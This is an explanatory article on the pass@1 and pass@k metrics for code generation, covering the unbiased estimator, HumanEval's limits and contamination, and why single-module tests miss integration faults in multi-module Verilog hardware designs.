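# Pass@1 for code generation: what it measures, what it assumes about sampling, and where it fails for multi-module hardware designs

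## How generated code is tested, and how hardware designs are put together

Pass@1 is the share of programming tasks that a language model solves in a single attempt. An attempt succeeds if the program passes the task's tests, however the code is written. Pass@1 is the single-attempt case of pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to short Python functions, and it became the standard way to compare models that write software. Chip design researchers later adopted it for circuits, where a task can be a system of many parts that must work together on every clock cycle.

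### How a model produces a program

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then uses the extended text to compute the next probabilities. A complete program generated this way is called a sample.

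Temperature controls how randomly the model draws each token. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%. At temperature 1, the model draws with those probabilities. Temperature 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and temperature 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A program of a few hundred tokens takes a few hundred draws, and a single different draw near the beginning changes the text on which all the later probabilities depend. Two attempts at the same prompt can therefore produce quite different programs, only one of which is correct.

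On ordinary servers, greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, even though it is meant to remove chance. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to a short prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and on a server that order depends on how many other requests it is processing. With the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. A pass@1 score measured at temperature 0 can therefore still shift slightly when someone repeats the run on a server without that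 fix.

### Scoring a program by running it

One of the tasks that Chen and colleagues used asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the list with 1 added to each. A correct solution fits on one line, and its unit tests are just calls whose right answers the author of the task already knows:

```python
def incr_list(l):
    return [i + 1 for i in l]

assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]
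assert incr_list([]) == []
```

Each `assert` line stops the run with an error if the two sides differ, and a sample passes only if none of them fails. These two tests are weak, because a function that ignored the numbers in the list and counted upwards from 2 would pass both. It would fail a third test with the list 5, 3, 5. "Correct" in a pass@1 figure always means correct on the tested inputs.

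The older alternative to testing was to compare the text of a sample with a reference solution. That works badly for code, because very different programs can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual similarity. They also argued that programmers judge each other's code by running tests on it.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task passes all its tests, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, also averaged over the tasks. The formula for estimating pass@k was published with HumanEval, the benchmark that includes the list function. A model's chance of passing can vary widely between tasks. For Codex, the 2021 OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, the chance of passing in one attempt was 0.9 on the list function, 0.17 on a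 function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters. A benchmark of those three tasks would give a pass@1 of about 36%, which is not close to the model's chance on any of them.

The score also depends on the sampling temperature. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A single attempt does best when it stays close to the most likely program, while a hundred attempts are more likely to include a correct one if they vary.

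### Modules, ports and the clock

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. Verilog looks like a programming language, but it describes pieces of circuitry that all operate at the same time, whereas a Python program runs line by line. The basic unit is the module, which Ma, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging in the Brave New World of Reconfigurable Hardware*, liken to a software function with a group of input and output signals. Those signals enter and leave through named ports, each with a fixed width in bits.

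The following circuit keeps a running total of the numbers that arrive at its input `x`. It consists of an adder, a register and a top module that joins them.

```verilog
module adder(input [15:0] a, input [15:0] b, output [15:0] sum);
  assign sum = a + b;
endmodule

module register(input clk, input reset, input [15:0] d, output reg [15:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) q <= 0;
    else       q <= d;
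endmodule

module top(input clk, input reset, input [15:0] x, output [15:0] total);
  wire [15:0] sum;
  adder    add1(.a(x), .b(total), .sum(sum));
  register reg1(.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .d(sum), .q(total));
endmodule
```

The adder has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs. At each rising edge of the clock signal `clk`, the register copies its input `d` to its output `q` and holds that value until the next rising edge, one clock cycle later. If `reset` is 1 at the edge, it stores zero instead. The top module contains one instance of each, and the notation `.b(total)` connects the adder's port `b` to the signal `total`. Because the register's output feeds back into the adder, each cycle adds the current `x` to the running total.

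In this style of description, called register-transfer level (RTL), the engineer specifies the registers and the logic that computes their next values, and software chooses the individual gates. Modules can contain other modules to any depth, forming a hierarchy. For example, the whole running-total circuit could be one small instance inside a signal processor.

*LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work in hardware design. Engineers first decide on the overall architecture, then design the blocks one by one and test each on its own. They then write a top module to join the blocks and test the whole system. Verification takes most of the effort, with a median of 50–60% of design time for custom chips.

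### Simulation, synthesis and equivalence

A testbench is the hardware counterpart of a set of unit tests: a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. A testbench for the running total would hold `reset` at 1 for a cycle or two, set it to 0, send in 200, 100 and 5, and check that `total` reaches 305. Running the testbench while a simulator executes the circuit description cycle by cycle is called functional simulation, and most hardware benchmarks use it to decide whether a sample passes.

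According to *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark of Verilog generation, a testbench misses a bug when its inputs never activate the faulty part of the circuit, or when the error never reaches an output that the testbench checks. In the hardware projects behind that benchmark, the median testbench exercised only about 67% of the design, and the median project had a single assertion, a line that checks a condition and reports an error if it fails.

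A testbench can also reject a correct design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit that takes in eight bits one after another and then raises a "valid" signal, a one-bit flag that marks the output as meaningful. The specification allows the circuit to raise the flag in the same cycle as the eighth bit or one cycle later. The testbench accepts only the later timing, so designs that use the earlier one fail. This problem is rare in Python tests because a function can return its answer whenever it is ready, while a hardware design must produce its output in the right cycle.

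A synthesis tool translates RTL into a network of gates and registers that a factory can build or a programmable chip can load, but some code that simulates well has no usable translation. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) describes generated state machines that passed simulation and failed synthesis, because the testbench never put them into a state for which the code had no instructions. Passing synthesis also doesn't show that a circuit behaves correctly. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), a bank of eight one-bit registers with a mistimed reset went through synthesis and on to a chip layout, yet it gave wrong outputs in 44 of 436 simulation samples, or about 10%.

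Formal equivalence checking goes further than either. A tool compares the new circuit with a trusted reference, called the golden implementation, and tries to prove that the two give the same outputs in every clock cycle for every possible input sequence. The adder has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, and a testbench usually tries a tiny fraction of them. An equivalence checker uses logical methods to cover all the cases without listing them. If the two circuits disagree on some input, the tool can report where. The proof doesn't rule out faults in the golden implementation, and an equivalent circuit would have the same faults.

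### How correct modules fail together

Every module in the running-total circuit can pass its own tests even though the circuit as a whole fails. The table gives the value of `total` in the first six cycles after reset ends, for the intended circuit and for three versions with one fault each.

| Cycle | `x` | Intended | Adder one cycle late | Port `b` only 8 bits wide | Reset inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
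| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 305 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 305 | 205 | 49 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 305 | 100 | 49 | 0 |

The late adder stores its sum in a register, initially zero, before passing it on. Designers often do this to let a circuit run at a higher clock speed. The adder is correct because its specification calls for the sum one cycle after the inputs, and its testbench allows for that delay. The top module doesn't allow for it, so the circuit keeps two totals, one for the first, third and fifth inputs and another for the rest, and outputs them alternately. The right total never appears, even a cycle late.

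Generated designs contain faults of this kind. In *CorrectHDL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write circuits and compared their outputs with those of reference circuits that a conventional tool had produced from the same C programs. One generated encryption circuit gave an undefined first output, and its second output was the right answer to the first test. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* describes the reverse error, in which models leave out the register at a module's output. The module still passes tests of its arithmetic, but the logic downstream of it breaks.

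The narrow port belongs to an adder designed to add an 8-bit number to a 16-bit one, which it does correctly. When the top module connects the 16-bit `total` to the 8-bit port, the connection drops the upper 8 bits. The result is wrong only when `total` exceeds 255. For example, 300 enters the adder as 44, so adding 5 gives 49 instead of 305. A testbench that sent in 5, 3 and 4 would get the expected 12 and report a pass.

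Tools detect width mismatches but may only issue a warning. Altera, which makes programmable chips, documents a warning that the extra bits have no effect when a 32-bit signal is connected to a 16-bit port of an adder component, and advises users to ignore it in that case. Swapped connections may not produce even a warning. The textbook *Verilog Quickstart* calls a wrong port order the most common connection error and notes that it may produce no warning if the resulting circuit is legal.

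In the last column, the register clears when its reset input is 0, a common convention, but the rest of the design resets when the input is 1. The register therefore runs while everything else is in reset and stays at 0 once the design starts working. Intel has an automated design check for this mistake, *LNT-30023*, and its guide describes the symptom as registers that look stuck at 0 or 1.

*SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) traces a subtler reset fault in an open-source graphics processor to a relay module that passed the reset signal through a register with no starting value. For one cycle, every module behind the relay received an unknown reset value instead of a 0 or 1. Verilog treats an unknown condition as not true, so logic that should have been clearing itself ran instead, which set off twelve overflow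 and underflow alarms in a counter. Fixing the relay silenced all twelve without any change to the counter's file.

Ma and colleagues collected 68 bugs from 19 hardware designs by human engineers, though not all of the bugs arose at the boundary between modules. The largest of their 13 categories was lost bits, with 12 cases. Another 10 were signals out of step with each other, such as a valid flag that rises a cycle before its data. Three came from misusing a correct module, for example by swapping the two inputs of a comparison circuit. The counts come mostly from bugs that developers had already found and fixed, so they are a poor guide to bugs that remain undetected.

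Xu and colleagues test generated designs again after joining the modules, because misconnected ports and misaligned valid signals may not show up when each module is tested alone. They compare the signals at the boundaries between modules as well as the final outputs, which helps to locate the fault. Pass@1 counts only whether the complete design passed on each attempt, so a system with one inverted reset scores the same as a system in which nothing works. A benchmark of single modules does not test whether the model can connect them.

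## HumanEval and the pass@k estimator

### Counting programs solved within a budget

Before language models could write whole functions, *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) measured how often a system could find a working program in a limited number of tries. The system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. The dataset contains 18,356 programs, averaging 14.7 lines, that people had written for 677 easy problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Fifty-nine crowdworkers wrote the pseudocode. For example, "set min_i to i" describes the line `int min_i = i;`.

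For each line of pseudocode, a translation model proposed up to 100 candidate lines of C++. The system joined one candidate per line into a program, starting with the most probable combination, then compiled the program and ran it on a few public tests. Each round counted as one trial. The system could submit only one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Kulal and colleagues called the share of tasks solved within B trials the "success rate at B". Taking the most probable candidate for every line solved 25.6% of tasks, while a search of 100 trials solved 44.7%.

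Their results also show why it matters to test whole programs. The model's first choice for a line was correct 84–87% of the time, yet on unseen problems only 18.2% of programs had a correct first choice in every line. Slightly fewer, 17.8%, worked, because some lines that were correct separately were incompatible with each other.

Chen and colleagues cite this work as the source of pass@k, but they changed what counts as an attempt. In the pseudocode system, earlier attempts affect later ones because the search skips programs it has already tried and can use a compiler error to decide which line to change. Chen's samples are independent. The model starts from the same prompt each time, with no information about earlier attempts, so it can repeat the same mistake in many samples.

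### The benchmark

HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, which describes what the function should do, often with examples. The model then writes the function body. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, where solutions to published problems are easy to find. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems.

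They also used the benchmark to test BLEU, a measure of textual similarity that often scores wrong programs above correct ones. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that a text shares with a reference. For the function that adds 1 to each number in a list, a program that subtracts 1 differs from the reference solution by a single character but is wrong for every list except an empty one. Kulal and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem in C++, where `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` differ in text but do the same thing when `b` is either true or false.

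Chen and colleagues computed the BLEU score of every program that their largest model generated for HumanEval at temperature 0.8. They plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The distributions overlapped on each problem, so no cutoff would have separated correct programs from incorrect ones. A model could therefore raise its BLEU score without solving more problems.

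### Deriving the estimator

The direct way to measure pass@k is to generate k samples for each task and count the tasks where at least one passes. This is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of samples, n, for each task and count the number that pass, c. They then calculate the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one that passes.

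Suppose a model writes five programs, A to E, and only A passes. There are ten possible groups of three programs. Six contain A (ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE and ADE) and four don't (BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE). The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 6/10, or 0.60.

In general, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) groups in total, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share with at least one passing sample is

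```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

and the benchmark score is the average of this number over all tasks. In the example, n = 5, c = 1 and k = 3, so the formula gives 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. If fewer than k samples fail, every group must include a passing one, and the estimate is 1.

At k = 1, each group is a single sample, and n − c of the n groups fail. The formula therefore reduces to 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n, the share of samples that pass. A pass@1 figure can be based on 200 attempts at each task, even though it estimates the chance of success in a single attempt.

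The estimator is unbiased, which means that it equals the true value on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Let p be the chance that one sample passes. Any k of the n samples are k independent attempts, so each group contains a passing sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k. Averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value; it only reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues prove the same result from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability that exactly i of the n samples pass. The expected share of groups with only failures is a sum over i from 0 to n − k:

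```text
E[ C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]
  = Σ  C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = Σ  C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = (1−p)^k · Σ  C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
  = (1−p)^k
```

The second step uses the identity C(n, i) · C(n − i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n − k, i). The last sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1.

### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

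A simpler method estimates p as c/n and substitutes it into the formula for k independent attempts, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the example this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, well below 0.60. It is the probability of drawing A at least once in three draws from the five programs if each program is put back before the next draw. Of the 125 possible sequences of draws, 64 never include A, and the other 61 give 61/125 = 0.488. Some sequences repeat a failing program, so they represent fewer than three separate attempts.

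The better answer would be 0.488 if the person running the test knew that the model's true chance of passing per sample was 20%. But they see only c, which varies from one experiment to the next. The table shows every possible result of drawing five samples from a model whose true chance is 20%.

| Passing samples (c) | Probability of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass@3 | Plug-in estimate |
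|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.600 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.488 | 0.415 |

The plug-in estimate averages 0.415 because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out. Underestimating p therefore lowers the estimate more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. For example, if c/n is 0% in one experiment and 40% in another, the average is the correct 20%, but the plug-in estimates of pass@3 are 0 and 0.784, which average only 0.392.

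The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. A laboratory that used the plug-in estimate could therefore raise its score by drawing more samples from the same model. With the unbiased formula, the expected score doesn't depend on n.

For n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits, so computing it directly is clumsy and can cause rounding problems. The official code instead multiplies the c factors 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n. The product is the chance that a group of k samples contains only failures, and the estimate is 1 minus that product. With n = 5, c = 2 and k = 3, the factors are 1/4 and 2/5, their product is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.9, as in the table. If only one of 200 samples passes, the only factor is 1 − 100/200, so that task contributes 0.5 to pass@100.

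The pass@k estimator requires n to count separate attempts at a whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an implementation that instead set n to the number of unit tests and c to the number of tests a single program passed. The paper constructs two examples of programs that fail the task but pass 40% of their tests. The mistaken calculation gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the program that passes 4 of 10 tests and 1 for the program that passes 2 of 5. At k = 1, it would give 0.4 for both, which is the share of tests passed, not pass@1.

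Generating enough samples can take a lot of computation. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the software that runs the benchmark, uses 200 samples per task in its example, or 32,800 programs in all. It doesn't report pass@k when there are fewer than k samples, because no unbiased estimate exists. Short Python functions are quick to generate and test, but tasks in many later benchmarks take much longer. Several groups have proposed ways to use fewer samples. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, fits one distribution to the chances of success on all the tasks, so that results on some tasks help to estimate the rest. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate and an interval around it. This method produced stable rankings of models from fewer samples on simulated data and mathematics competitions.

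### A score belongs to a model and its settings

Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and calculated pass@k for k up to 100. They used nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.95, which draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. This excludes very unlikely tokens, any of which could ruin a program.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" found that the best temperatures for a 679-million-parameter Codex model were 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. It then used those two temperatures to compare Codex models of different sizes. For GPT-Neo, an open model tested for comparison, it ran the benchmark at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and reported the best result.

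The choice of temperature can change a score by several points. Codex-S is Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. Its largest version has a pass@1 of 37.7% in the paper's main comparison, but 32.2% in a later table for samples at temperature 0.8. The paper is inconsistent about which temperature produced the higher figure. The text gives 0 for Codex-S at pass@1, while a caption gives 0.8 for all samples. The text is more likely to be right, since 0.8 produced the lower score.

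Pass@k also depends on the prompt. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a pass@5 of 0.988 with one system prompt and 0.793 with another. The prompts gave the model different agent names but otherwise set the same tasks. The test had only ten tasks, with eight samples each, so chance may explain part of the gap.

A pass@1 figure therefore depends on the model, its temperature, its prompt and the rule for cutting off its output, and papers differ in all of these. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, notes that most papers use the newer estimator, but some still seem to compute pass@k by generating exactly k samples and counting the solved tasks. Two pass@10 figures may therefore come from different sampling settings and different formulas.

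### What the average hides

The following scores are from 2021. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt, so these older scores are useful now for showing how pass@k changes as k grows.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.41% | 11.27% | 21.37% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.62% | 15.74% | 27.74% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.17% | 20.37% | 36.27% |
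| Codex, 12 billion | 28.81% | 46.81% | 72.31% |

The largest Codex model solved an average of 28.81% of the 164 problems with one attempt at each. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 1 − 0.7119^10, or about 97%, with ten attempts at each and practically all of them with a hundred. The actual figures were 46.81% and 72.31%, so about 45 problems would have remained unsolved even after a hundred attempts at each.

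This is because problems differ widely in difficulty. The table shows how more attempts affect the results on the three example HumanEval tasks, whose average pass@1 was about 36%.

| Task | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each number in a list | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| Undo a scrambling of letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
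| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| Three tasks of equal difficulty | 36% | 99% | 100% |

Extra attempts barely help on the first task, because the model already solves it, and they help only slowly on the third. Most of the gain from ten attempts comes from the second task. A benchmark's pass@1 alone therefore doesn't determine its pass@10.

The difference in temperature doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature for large k because it solved more problems. With the temperature that was best for a single attempt, pass@10 and pass@100 would probably have been even further below 97% and 100%.

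Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same effect on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly. They describe it with the power law

```text
−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)
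```

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left side is approximately the share of problems still unsolved.

The power law comes from tasks that the model has almost no chance of solving. If the chances of success on different tasks are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Pass@1 is then 50%, and ten attempts still leave 9.1% of the tasks unsolved, almost all of them tasks where the model's chance was close to zero. If every task had a 50% chance, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent b depends on how many of these very hard tasks there are. In their data on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, one model had no such group of very hard cases, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

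A pass@1 of 50% can thus describe very different models. One might always solve half the tasks and never the other half, while another has a 50% chance on each task. With a second attempt, the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches 75%. If both attempts have to pass, a measure called pass^2, the first model still scores 50% but the second drops to 25%. In general, pass^k is the probability that all k attempts pass.

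Current models show similar gaps. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts, the five best models reach 96–98% at pass@1. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1, but 29.4 points behind on a version of pass^4 scored over groups of four prompts. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

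### Choosing one program out of many

Pass@100 is the success rate when someone can generate 100 programs, run the benchmark's own tests on all of them and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues describe this as selection by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. A programmer using an autocomplete tool has no such oracle, and the tool has to show one suggestion, usually before anyone has written a test for the code.

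*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* therefore tests ways to choose a program without running it. One method averages the log-probabilities the model gave to each program's tokens and picks the program with the highest average. For the largest Codex-S model, choosing among 100 samples this way solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. An oracle that picks a correct program whenever the 100 samples include one solved 77.5%. Ranking by probability achieved only about a sixth of the oracle's gain over a single sample. On 33% of the problems, the samples included a correct program but the method picked a wrong one.

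Ranking programs by the sum of their token log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Each token lowers the sum, so the method favours short programs whether or not they are correct. Using a second model to score how well the original docstring matched each program beat random choice but did worse than the average log-probability.

Selection works much better when a few tests are available. APPS, a benchmark of problems from coding websites, includes three example inputs and outputs in its problem descriptions. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that got all three examples right, and calculated the pass rate of the remaining programs, which they called filtered pass@k.

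| APPS problems | Raw pass@1 | Raw pass@100 | Raw pass@1000 | Filtered pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 20.20% | 25.02% | 22.78% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.04% | 3.70% | 2.64% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 1.05% | 3.23% | 3.04% |

On the introductory problems, submitting one program that had passed the filter worked more than five times as often as submitting one at random. The success rate came close to the 25.02% that an oracle could reach by choosing from all 1,000 programs. Filtering on the examples removed most of the wrong programs, and on problems Codex could solve at all, the remaining programs were usually correct.

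The filtered figure is a pass@1 only in the sense that one program goes on to the hidden tests. Producing it takes 1,000 samples and a test run for each, which is far more work than a single attempt. It is closer than ordinary pass@k to the method of Kulal and colleagues, whose system used public tests to choose one final program and hidden tests to judge it. Comparing a filtered 22.78% with another model's raw pass@1 partly measures the value of the filter. Chen and colleagues also note that a lower temperature could raise their raw pass@1 figures, since they used 0.6 for every k.

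### HumanEval in 2026

HumanEval no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. According to the AI software company Klu, developers of leading models in 2026 report HumanEval scores, if at all, only for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists HumanEval among its legacy evaluations.

HumanEval's problems were fairly easy from the start. In *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five postgraduate students with at least three years of Python experience rated the difficulty of all 164. By majority vote, 84.8% were easy, 14.6% were medium and 0.6% (one problem) was hard. Five basic topics, such as arithmetic and simple data structures, accounted for 72.1% of the problems, and none dealt mainly with trees, graphs or linked lists. A high score is weak evidence that a model can write larger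 programs, and Codex itself did much worse when a docstring chained several operations together.

Memorization is now a more serious problem. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so models can learn its solutions from their training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave base models a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let them keep writing after they had finished the answer. Some wrote out the next problems in the benchmark, which were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of those problems.

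They counted a problem as leaked only if a model reproduced the full description and the full reference solution, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's score with its leaked problems marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original score | Score with leaked problems marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.00% | 3.66% |
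| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.78% | 25.76% |

The adjusted scores don't estimate how well these models can program, because a model might be able to solve an easy problem it has memorized, and the adjustment gives it no credit for that. The leaks do show that the original scores don't separate programming from recall. Two other base models reproduced far fewer problems, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. These are minimums for the share of problems each model saw in training, because a model can have seen a problem without reproducing it word for word in this test.

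Newer benchmarks have also had problems with contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop using the benchmark, a popular set of real software repairs, partly because of growing contamination.

Researchers still use HumanEval to study methods of testing and prompting, where a familiar benchmark that takes little compute is more useful than a hard one. Verine and colleagues tried their estimator on it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used HumanEval+, a version with many more tests, to measure how a prompt's wording affects pass@1.

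The pass@k formula is now used for much more than Python functions. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) calls the unbiased estimator standard for code benchmarks. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies pass@k to competition mathematics, with k up to 32, to check whether a model can still find varied solutions after training. Pass@1 alone would not show this.

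## ChiProgramBench and the uncertainty of a single attempt

An attempt at a hardware task can take hours, so researchers usually run each task a few times rather than 200. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave every model three attempts at each task, which is enough to see how often a second attempt repeats the result of the first.

### Rebuilding a circuit from its pins

In ChiProgramBench, released in November 2026, an agent must build a replacement for a working circuit without looking inside it. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reading the results before deciding what to do next. The agent sends signals to the circuit's input pins, reads the output pins and tries to work out what the circuit does. It then submits a netlist, which lists the gates and registers in its design and the wires between them.

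The 18 circuits come from open-source projects and include processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. The smallest contains about 3,700 standard cells, the ready-made gates and registers that engineers use to build a chip, and the largest about 648,400. The benchmark has 2,808 hidden tests covering 37.3 million clock cycles. A submission passes a task only if every output bit that the tests compare is correct in every test. Gou and colleagues also ran deliberately broken netlists, such as one with an output delayed by a cycle, and each failed at least one test. Passing every test doesn't prove that a netlist is equivalent to the original.

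Each task has two versions. The black-box version identifies the clock and reset pins for the agent, but gives only the width and direction of most other pins. The function-guided version adds the circuit's purpose and each pin's role.

Six models made three attempts at each of the 18 tasks in both settings, for 648 attempts in all. Each attempt could last up to six hours. The table shows how many of each model's 54 attempts per setting passed every test.

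| Model | Black-box | Function-guided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 of 324 | 51 of 324 |

Whether an attempt passes can depend on a single experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 169 tests of an Ethernet circuit in five of six attempts. In the other, it never tried sending a packet to the address 255.255.255.255, which the original circuit handles differently from other addresses, and its design failed 25 tests.

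### Three attempts at the same task

Gou and colleagues grouped the attempts by model, task and setting, which gives 216 groups of three. At least one attempt passed in 43 of the groups. The table compares the groups' results with those expected if every attempt had the same 15.7% chance of passing.

| Passes in three attempts | Groups observed | Groups expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
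| 0 | 173 | 129 |
| 1 | 7 | 72 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 23 | 1 |

The 43 successful groups contain 23 × 3 + 13 × 2 + 7 = 102 passes, which matches the total in the first table. Pass@1 is therefore 102/648, or 15.7%. Pass@3 is 43/216, or 19.9%, and all three attempts pass in 23/216, or 10.6%. If every attempt had the same 15.7% chance of passing, pass@3 would be about 40% (1 − 0.843³), and all three attempts would pass in about 0.4% of groups (0.157³).

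Two extra attempts therefore helped much less than you would expect from the average. Most groups had little chance of a pass, and a smaller number passed nearly every time. If one attempt in a group passed, another passed about 80% of the time. Some groups were less consistent. On a Fourier transform circuit, one of Kimi K3.1 Pro's three attempts passed every test and another passed none.

Some of this pattern comes from differences between models. GLM-5.3 never passed, so its 36 groups would be in the top row however much the tasks differed. But the two strongest models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also had very uneven results across tasks. Together they passed 87 of 216 attempts, or 40%. If each attempt had a 40% chance of passing on every task, all three attempts would have passed in about 5 of their 72 groups. The actual number was at least 20, because the other four models had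 too few passes to account for more than three of the 23 groups where all three attempts passed.

### Pass^k and measures in between

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task pass, averaged over tasks. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to succeed with every customer, so the chance of at least one success in several tries is of little use. With c passes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate for one task is

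```text
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

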